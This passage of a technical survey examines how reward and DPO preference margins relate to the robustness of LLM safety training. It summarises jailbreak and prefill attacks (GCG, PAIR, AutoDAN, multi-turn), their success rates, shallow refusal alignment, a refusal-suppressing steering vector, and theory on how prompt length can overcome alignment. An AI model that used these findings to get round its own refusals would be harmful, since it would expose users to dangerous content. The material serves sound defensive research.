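Here r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the language model's own. Two common selection rules disagree about pairs with wide margins in both scores. Selecting by the explicit margin, the gap in r, treats such a pair as valuable, while selecting by the implicit margin, the gap in r̂, treats it as already learned. Alignment potential resolves the conflict by giving the pair a low score.

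The absolute values protect against labeling errors. For the pair that the reward model mislabeled, with an explicit margin of 6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5, the formula gives 0.7. Without absolute values, it would give 11.7, and the pair would rank among the most valuable in the dataset. GPT-4's labels also matched the reward model's more often on pairs selected with the absolute values.

This protection could hurt safety training because the formula does not distinguish errors in the reward model from errors in the language model. If the language model strongly prefers a harmful answer and the reward model correctly prefers the refusal, the formula again gives the pair a low score, although the developer needs that pair most.

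Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential beat training on a random 40% on two chat benchmarks, neither of which measures safety. For the two models tested, the gains were 2.5 and 6.2 points on one benchmark and 4.7 and 7.1 on the other. Because DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training, Huang and colleagues instead used the length-normalized margin multiplied by a constant β, which they had to tune. If β is close to zero, the rule selects pairs by explicit margin alone, and if β is very large, it selects those with the smallest length-normalized margins.

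*Less is More* recommends training on pairs with large implicit margins, and Huang and colleagues recommend pairs with small ones, yet both report better models. They can both be right because their margins come from different models. *Less is More* uses a separate model that has already had some preference training, so its margin provides a second check on whether the label is correct. Huang and colleagues use the model about to be trained, so a large margin means it has little left to learn from that pair.

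### Why a change of wording hurts implicit margins more

Only the implicit rewards failed Razin, Lin and colleagues' paraphrase test, with an accuracy of about 2%. The researchers attribute this to implicit rewards relying more on the exact tokens of the training answers.

Both rewards can come from the same language model and the same training pairs. An explicit reward is a weighted sum of the features h(x, y) that the model computes after reading the prompt and the whole answer. If only the weights change, a training pair with margin m changes the margin m̃ on a new pair at a rate proportional to

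$$\sigma(-m)\,\big(h(\tilde x,\tilde y_s) - h(\tilde x,\tilde y_u)\big)\cdot\big(h(x,y_s) - h(x,y_u)\big)$$

This rate depends on how the model represents the answers. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, that's something I won't do" share few words, but a good language model will represent them similarly, so training on one refusal raises the score of the other.

In Im and Li's one-token setting, by contrast, an implicit margin doesn't change if the new pair shares no token with the training pair, however similar the meaning. With longer answers and trainable features, the margin can change, since paraphrases usually share some tokens and the features can shift too, but not necessarily in the right direction. If training had no effect on the paraphrases, every margin would be zero and the accuracy would be about 50%. An accuracy of 2% means that training pushed the margins in the wrong direction,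 perhaps through the same interactions between similar answers that cause likelihood displacement.

Explicit rewards seem to have an advantage over implicit rewards only when the wording changes. In Razin, Lin and colleagues' larger experiments, explicit rewards ranked pairs better after paraphrasing or translation, but implicit rewards did about as well or better on pairs from a different domain.

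### When helpfulness and safety labels conflict

A margin can match the labels perfectly and still favor the harmful answer. Suppose 60% of raters are told to choose the more helpful answer to a harmful request, and 40% are told to choose the less harmful one. The first group picks the harmful answer and the second picks the refusal, so a perfectly calibrated reward model gives the harmful answer a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

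Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the raters' instructions "hidden context" because they affect the labels but are not given to the reward model. They prove that with enough data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over all the other answers. The Borda count does not measure how much raters gain or lose from an answer. If the helpful answer is worth 1 point to the first group (60% of raters) and −100 points to the second (40%), its expected value is 0.6 − 40 = −39.4, but the margin is still 0.41 in its favor.

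Raters judged half of the response pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then collected pairs of one safe and one jailbroken response to known jailbreak prompts and counted how often each reward model scored the jailbroken response higher.

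| Reward model | Training data | Jailbroken response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, lower quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
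| Categorical distribution, lower quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary reward model trained on both halves ranked the unsafe completion above the safe one in a quarter of the pairs. A developer who trained a chatbot with this reward would teach it to comply with those jailbreaks. However, the percentages describe the reward model's scores, not the attack success rate (ASR) of a finished chatbot.

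The last four rows use distributional preference learning, which outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The model learns both from ordinary preference labels by minimizing

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where answer 1 is the preferred one and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters disagree about a certain type of answer, the loss is lower with a large s. The spread reflects disagreement between the hidden standards and would remain even with unlimited data.

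The remedy is to compare answers by a low quantile of their reward distributions instead of the mean. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the 1% quantile is μ − 2.33s. Suppose a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a jailbroken response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The jailbroken response scores 1 point higher by the mean, but the refusal scores 2.5 points higher by the 1% quantile (−1.2 versus −3.7).

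With the categorical version, which spreads its probability over a fixed set of possible scores, using the quantile reduced the errors from 32.1% to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy unchanged. Part of this gain only offsets a loss, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when judged by their means. An ordinary reward model trained only on the harmlessness half had a much lower error rate, 3.7%, so a developer who knows which standard each rater used should probably train two models and combine them explicitly. The quantile is more useful when nobody recorded the standard, but it penalizes every answer that raters disagree about, including good answers to controversial questions.

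Very few bad labels can cause the same kind of problem. In the WildReward data, some correct refusals of harmful requests were labeled as bad answers because users had complained about them. Peng and colleagues used another language model to find and correct about 572 of these labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. The correction raised the share of sensitive prompts on which their 4-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the share of ordinary prompts on which the model preferred the helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%. Much of this would not show up in overall accuracy and calibration figures, because the two changes partly cancel.

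### Reward variance

The size of the margin matters in another way when a reward model is used to train a language model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the speed of learning depends on how far apart they are. The quantity that matters is the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model currently writes. It has a direct connection to margins:

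$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The reward variance is thus half the average squared margin between two on-policy answers. When this variance is low, all answers get nearly the same reward, and training does little to favor one over another. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that as the variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3.

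If the model either refuses a harmful request or complies, and all refusals get one score and all harmful answers a lower one, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p)m², where p is the share of refusals and m is the explicit margin. The last column shows this variance raised to the power of −1/3, scaled so that the first row equals 1.

| Share of refusals | Explicit margin | Reward variance | Relative minimum training time |
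|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 0.032 | 2.9 |

Accuracy is perfect in all three cases. In the second row, the reward model barely separates the two kinds of answer. In the third, the margin is as wide as in the first, but the language model writes so few refusals that its samples rarely include both kinds of answer. A wide margin on a fixed pair therefore doesn't guarantee a useful training signal, and a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for another.

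The researchers also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This result holds for a simplified model with a separate parameter for every possible answer. Variance and accuracy interacted in the same way in their experiments with real models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a substitute reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

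Accuracy still matters. If a reward model scores jailbroken responses much higher than refusals, high variance means the policy learns the wrong behavior faster. Variance also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling them all quadruples it, so the experiments used normalized rewards.

### What benchmark scores predict

Most reward-model benchmarks report only accuracy on fixed answers, so they don't measure calibration or variance. A single score can also be misleading, as the results for WildReward and ArmoRM show. ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench, while neither size of WildReward scored above 86.0%. But when Peng and colleagues used each to label new answers during DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model trained with WildReward averaged 62.6% on six general benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for the one trained with ArmoRM. RM-Bench, which includes pairs designed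 to mislead a model that relies on style or length, had correctly ranked WildReward higher.

Agnihotri and Kapoor found a similar reversal between test formats. An ordinary reward model had a better Brier score than their judge on RewardBench 2 (0.153 against 0.214), but a worse one when the task was to predict whether a single sampled answer was correct (0.217 against 0.184). Both had been calibrated with 100 labels.

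RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. In most of its tests, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Another part uses questions with several equally correct answers and checks whether the score differences among them are small compared with the gap to the wrong answers. This is close to the measure suggested above for pairs of refusals.

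Its developers compared the scores with results in two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, higher benchmark scores went with clearly better results. The scores were a less reliable guide in reinforcement learning, where even high-scoring reward models gave disappointing results if they came from a different family of base models than the language model being trained. One possible reason, based on Razin, Wang and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model may separate answers from its own family well and those from another family poorly.

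## Whether a margin on plain requests carries over to altered requests

Almost all the margins discussed so far come from plainly worded harmful requests, with each completion scored from its first token. In use, a request may take another form. How much of the margin carries over then depends partly on how similarly the model represents the plain and altered prompts. The model may also have written a few compliant words before the point where it could refuse. The total margin is a poor guide in this second case because it doesn't show which part of the text the margin comes from.

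### Splitting the margin by token

The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a safe completion s and an unsafe completion u of equal length, the log-probability margin M is therefore also a sum over positions:

$$M = \sum_{t} m_t, \qquad m_t = \log \pi(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) - \log \pi(u_t \mid x, u_{<t})$$

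In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) treat m_t as the preference signal at position t and argue that the sum of m_t up to some early cut-off captures most of the total signal. To show why this matters for safety, the table gives the log-probabilities that two invented models assign to both completions, each 20 tokens long.

| Token positions | Shallow model, refusal | Shallow model, harmful answer | Deep model, refusal | Deep model, harmful answer |
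|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −0.5 | −13.5 | −0.5 | −3.75 |
| 6–20 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −17.25 |
| Total | −8 | −21 | −8 | −21 |

Both models have a log-probability margin of 13 and a length-normalized margin of 0.65. In the shallow model, the whole margin comes from the first five tokens, so once those tokens of the harmful answer are in place, it is about 17,000 times as likely as the deep model to finish the answer.

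Even the split margin doesn't compare the model's options at a given moment. At position 6, it compares the next word of a refusal with the next word of a harmful answer, and a value of zero means only that both texts continue equally smoothly. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, define a margin that starts from one partial response τ. With the sign reversed so that positive values favor refusal, it is

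$$M(\tau) = \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid \tau) - \log \pi(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \tau)$$

If the shallow model gives a refusal a log-probability of −25 after five harmful tokens, this margin is −25 + 7.5 = −17.5, although the margin from the start was 13.

Explicit margins can also depend on the opening of a completion. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on shortened completions and tested them on RewardBench. With one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% after training on full completions, 76.4% with only the first 40% of each completion and 69.9% with the first 25%. With another, keeping only the first 50% raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%. They warn that training on shortened answers may improve such scores while moving models further from what people value.

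### How far into an answer refusals reach

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first tokens of an answer. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. They measured the KL divergence between each chat model's next-token predictions and its base model's at every position in the harmful answer. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment.

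The base models rarely gave harmful answers when their responses started with the first few words of a refusal. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 2.1% when its response began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has been trained on many refusals and can already continue one, so safety training can succeed on plain requests by teaching the model only to begin a refusal.

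Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but its refusals were correspondingly easy to bypass. The table shows how often its output was harmful when a response began without a refusal, before and after the researchers retrained the model.

| Tokens of a harmful answer already present | Original chat model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
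| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Qi, Panda and colleagues retrained the model on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, which trained the model to refuse even after it had begun to comply. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities, and its win rate on a general benchmark fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model was also more resistant to attacks that change the prompt. Under the automated attack GCG, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench.

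The original model refused every plain request, so its margins between refusals and harmful answers were presumably wide. Those margins would not have shown that it failed more than 40% of the time when started five tokens into an answer. Retraining probably did widen the total margin, because the divergence from the base model rose sharply on the later tokens of harmful answers. Kumar and colleagues' staged training also lowered the probability of those later tokens and made prefill attacks less successful. A change in the total margin can therefore accompany a real improvement, but the size of the change alone doesn't show whether later tokens contributed to it.

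The first tokens also affect whether refusals persist through further training. After harmless fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR on harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a penalty that mainly limited changes to the first five tokens, it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma's ASR hardly changed with or without the penalty, so not every model loses its refusals this easily.

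### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute shallow alignment partly to the training data, because people don't normally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on the gradients. It relies on what they call autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Suppose the model is trained on a refusal that begins "I cannot help with that". The supervised loss raises the score of a token with probability p by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05, this factor is 0.95. After "I cannot", the next word might already have a probability of 0.99, which leaves a factor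 of 0.01. Later tokens of the refusal contribute little to training because the model already predicts them.

For the formal version, they assume that after some position the base model gives every next token in the training texts a probability above 1 − ε. At those later positions, the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities is then smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14C. The result covers DPO as well as supervised training, because DPO's gradient consists of the same token-level terms and a harmful answer, once begun, is just as predictable as a refusal. The first update barely changes the later positions, so they stay predictable and the next update barely changes them either. Lyu and colleagues extend this argument to any fixed number of sufficiently small steps.

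DPO probably adds to the problem. A pair's weight in training falls as its margin grows, so once the early tokens have produced a wide margin, training does little to change the later ones.

The measurements partly support this account. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, two Llama base models gave the next token a much higher probability after the first few positions. But the average leveled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty that the theorem assumes. With ε = 0.5, the bound is no tighter than one that holds for any set of next-token probabilities. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that real models have only a weaker form of the assumed property, but argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible.

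They also use their margin in training. Their method selects, from a set of partial responses, the one after which the model most strongly favors continuing the harm, and trains the model to refuse from that point. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this lowered the ASR under GCG from 34.5% to 2.5%. Under three other automated attacks, the ASR was already below 8% and fell to 1% or less.

The decisive tokens don't have to come first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. It reports that the divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. In such a model, a margin on the first tokens would mostly compare two ways of starting an assessment.

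### DOOR and the limits of the DPO gradient

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO is badly suited to teaching refusals because it gives a pair less weight as the pair's margin widens. With β = 0.5, the value in this study, the weight falls to 0.7% once training has widened the log-probability margin by 10. DPO then almost stops making the refusal more likely, even if the refusal is still improbable.

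Their alternative, called DOOR, separates the two goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi(y_s \mid x, y_{u,<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term trains the model to refuse after a random number of tokens from the harmful answer, and the second makes the whole harmful answer less likely. The training signal towards the refusal now fades only as the refusal becomes probable, not as the margin widens.

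A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the most important refusal tokens. Each token's weight is (π*/π_ref)^(1/τ), where π* is a model already trained on preferences and τ is a constant. The logarithm of π*/π_ref is the token's implicit reward without the factor β. With τ = 5, a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5 gets a weight of 2.2, and one whose probability hasn't changed gets a weight of 1. Words such as "cannot" received high weights when they followed a harmful opening.

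The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B in percent. AutoDAN is another automated attack, and the multi-turn test spreads the request over a conversation.

| Training | Prefill | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| Supervised refusals after bad starts | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
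| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 |

In this study's own training runs, DPO did much worse than the other methods when the response had already begun harmfully, but about as well as supervised training under GCG and AutoDAN. A margin on plain pairs would probably have missed this weakness, because DPO trains the model to widen that margin. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that after a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the tokens of a refusal a lower average log-probability than the original model did.

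They conclude that the ASR under prefill attacks is a reliable measure of overall robustness, but their own results contain a strong counterexample. Representation rerouting, an earlier defense that changes a model's internal features, had a higher ASR under prefill attacks than any of the models they trained, but the lowest ASR under the other three attacks. They tested a version released by other researchers, so its training data also differed. Still, if results under one attack can be this misleading about another, a margin measured without any attack is unlikely to reliably predict robustness to all of them.

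### OPSA and attacks on the opening

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it holds the prompts and starting models fixed. Its method, OPSA, gives a frozen copy of the model an extra instruction that makes the copy more careful. The model in training writes its own answers without the instruction and learns to match the careful copy's predictions at every token. On 500 harmful requests, the two copies of a small Qwen model initially disagreed most within the first 10 tokens, and the disagreement faded after about 30.

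The baseline, ThinkSafe, trains on a fixed set of answers that the same model wrote earlier. The table gives the ASR in percent for ThinkSafe and then for OPSA. The first column covers plain requests from HarmBench, and the others cover four families of attack.

| Model | Plain | Prefill | Human-written | PAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 2.3 | 12.8 / 9.9 | 5.0 / 6.1 | 25.8 / 33.8 |
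| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 / 0.3 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 12.6 | 6.6 / 2.3 | 22.0 / 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8 / 1.8 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.9 / 25.0 | 14.3 / 3.6 | 26.1 / 31.5 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 34.8 / 25.8 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 8.4 / 4.8 | 8.2 / 0.4 | 10.8 / 20.9 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 18.0 / 20.5 |

OPSA lowered the ASR under prefill attacks for all five models, which fits its focus on the opening tokens. Under the other attacks, it did better in only eight of 15 comparisons, with one tie. PAIR, which adapts to the model's replies, remained the most difficult attack for OPSA, which had a higher ASR than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

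Fu and colleagues don't report margins, so plain ASR has to serve as a proxy. In 11 of the 19 untied comparisons between methods on the same model, the method with the lower plain ASR also had the lower ASR under attack, which is hardly better than chance. On R1-Distill-8B, OPSA nearly halved the plain ASR but nearly doubled the ASR for human-written jailbreaks.

Plain requests were more informative about large differences between models. Among the five ThinkSafe models, Qwen3-8B had the lowest ASR on plain requests and under every attack, and R1-Distill-1.5B had the highest. Plain requests may therefore be somewhat useful for choosing between two very different models, but of very little use for choosing between two training methods for the same model.

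A margin might predict robustness to altered requests better than the plain ASR does, because it can still distinguish two models when neither fails on plain requests. But a developer would also have to check how often the model refuses harmless requests. OPSA beat ThinkSafe on all four attacks with Qwen3-1.7B, yet the model's refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose from 7.6% to 20.8%.

### SAVeR² and models that refuse every plain request

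*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A second language model grades whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether the whole output is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is still useful. Reinforcement learning then raises these grades. The trained model's divergence from its base model stays high across token positions on safety data but low on general data. This divergence may partly reflect a new style of reasoning, so it doesn't prove that the model can recover from a bad start.

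In one comparison, SAVeR² and three other safety-trained models refused every plain request from AdvBench, but they resisted different percentages of attacks, as the table shows. TAP is another automated attack.

| | TARS | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCG | 84 | 89 | 84 | 96 |
| PAIR | 96 | 94 | 84 | 98 |
| TAP | 98 | 98 | 92 | 98 |

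The refusal rate on plain requests could not have ranked these models. Their margins could have differed, and it would have been easy to test whether the margins ranked the models correctly, but Sun and Liu's team report no margins.

Their results on two other benchmarks show that the ranking can also change. Among 7-billion-parameter models, RealSafe-R1 had the highest share of safe responses to plain StrongReject requests, at 99.8%, but its share fell to 89.9% under PAIR. A model trained with standard reinforcement learning and a single safety reward scored only 92.0% on the plain requests, but 99.2% on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, where it had the best result of any method. Perhaps that model had learned to respond cautiously to elaborate prompts in general, which a margin on plain pairs wouldn't measure.

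### A margin as a cost in prompt length

Theory gives a reason why a wide margin need not hold up when the prompt changes. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component P₊ and a badly behaved one P₋, which has a small weight α. Context changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After a context c, the log-odds in favor of good behavior are

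$$\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \log\frac{P_-(c)}{P_+(c)}$$

The first term resembles a margin on plain requests. The second grows when the context is more typical of the badly behaved component. If an added sentence can shift the log-odds by an average of b (their paper calls this β), the total shift grows in proportion to the number of sentences, and any finite starting margin eventually runs out. They prove that some prompt brings the model's behavior within ε of the bad component's level, or beyond it, with a length of

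$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. Conversely, if no sentence could shift the log-odds by more than B, a margin of M would require at least M/B sentences just to reach even odds. In this model, then, a margin sets a cost in prompt length and is never an absolute barrier.

For Llama models and two behaviors, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and b at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives these lengths:

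| log(1/α) | b = 5 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.8 sentences | 1.2 sentences |
| 30 | 7.2 sentences | 1.8 sentences |

Raising log(1/α) from 18 to 30 makes the badly behaved component about 160,000 times less likely at the start, but adds at most 2.4 sentences to the guaranteed length. The guaranteed length depends just as much on b. As with the Lipschitz guarantee from margin theory, the useful quantity is the margin divided by how much a change to the input can shift the margin.

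Safety training may affect both parts of this ratio. Wolf and colleagues found that b was about five times as large in a chat model as in its pretrained version. Suppose training raised log(1/α) from 6 to 18 and b from 4 to 20. The margin would look much better, but the length in the formula would fall from 3.0 sentences to 1.2. Wolf and colleagues leave open whether this happens in general, since their evidence comes from only two behaviors.

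*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) measured the first-token refusal gap, which is the score of the most likely refusal word minus that of the most likely compliant word. The median gap was 12.7 in Llama-3.2-1B and only 1.5 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but attack success rates were similar, at 91% and 95%. A wide gap can fail to prevent attacks if the first token's scores are also easy to shift.

The theorem has important limits. The two behaviors were agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not compliance with dangerous requests. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a separately fine-tuned model in place of the bad component. The proof also assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one as the context grows. α covers every way of behaving badly, but a preference pair contains only one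 harmful answer, so a margin on pairs is at best a rough estimate of the first term.

Even so, it can help if an attack needs a longer prompt, because a service can limit prompt length. In the theory, each well-behaved reply during a conversation also moves the odds back towards good behavior, so the guaranteed length grows with the amount of text the model has written. The protection a given margin provides depends on b, which a developer can't learn from plain requests alone.

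## Average margins and rare failures

Most margins in this literature are averages over a hundred or more pairs, but harm comes from the prompts on which a model is weakest. To see how much an average can hide, suppose a developer could measure the log-odds of refusal over compliance on every harmful prompt, counting all possible wordings of both, and that these log-odds are normally distributed.

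| Mean log-odds | Standard deviation | Prompts that favor compliance | Average chance of compliance per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | fewer than one in a trillion | 0.06% |
| 8 | 4 | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1 | about one in 3.5 million | 1.1% |

The first two models have the same average, but the second complies about 60 times as often. The third has a much lower average than the second but is safer by both measures. Reporting the standard deviation along with the mean would reveal the second model's failures, since 200 test prompts would include about five that favor compliance. It would not reveal a failure that affects one prompt in a million, because a test set of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it.

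### Many answers to the same prompt

Rare failures also occur within a single prompt, because a model samples its answers at random. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the probability p of a harmful answer to a prompt is 1/1,000 per attempt, a thousand attempts produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time. The log-odds of a safe answer to that prompt are 6.9, which would look like a large margin in a table.

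Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how common such prompts are. They gave five chat models 313 plainly worded harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. The table compares these answers with the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
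|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one attempt but not after 10,000. Some of the harmful answers may be errors by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests after 10,000 attempts each, even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, but someone would have to read the flagged answers to find out how much of Llama's 74% is real.

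The margin on one written pair is a poor substitute for p. A model that complies 99% of the time could still produce the log-probabilities of the first example pair, −20 for the refusal and −60 for the harmful answer, because the 99% is spread across an enormous number of harmful wordings.

Angell and colleagues estimate p for all harmful answers together, with far fewer samples than direct counting needs. They add a vector to the model's internal states that makes it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this unsafe version, and count each harmful answer in proportion to

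$$\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each is 5,000 times as probable under the unsafe version as under the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, so together they count as 0.05, and the estimated rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would usually find no harmful ones. The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's weights.

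These estimates also show that a model's result on one wording of a request can be a poor guide to its results on others. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewrite. The log-odds against a harmful answer fell from 13.9 to 1.5. A typical rewrite would raise the probability less, but a deployed model will also receive the riskiest wordings.

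### From a small test set to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test set. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behavior. Even if no test query has produced the behavior, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest can indicate what probabilities a larger set would contain.

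The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then at the high end

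$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In the following invented example, the first two rows come from a test set of 1,000 queries and the rest come from the extended line.

| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
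| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold step multiplies log p by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast doesn't use the average over the 1,000 test queries.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which supplies the unsafe term in a log-probability margin. They computed this probability for two Claude models and the corresponding base models, then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

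They compared this with a forecast that takes the mean and standard deviation of all the test scores and assumes a normal distribution. Both forecasts use the same log-probabilities, so the comparison is almost a direct test of averages against tails. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, mean and standard deviation |
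|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail-based forecast was more accurate in every comparison. For the share of queries above a threshold, the average-based forecast's error rose from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000. More data can't help much if the assumed shape of the distribution is wrong. The average-based method also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail-based method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

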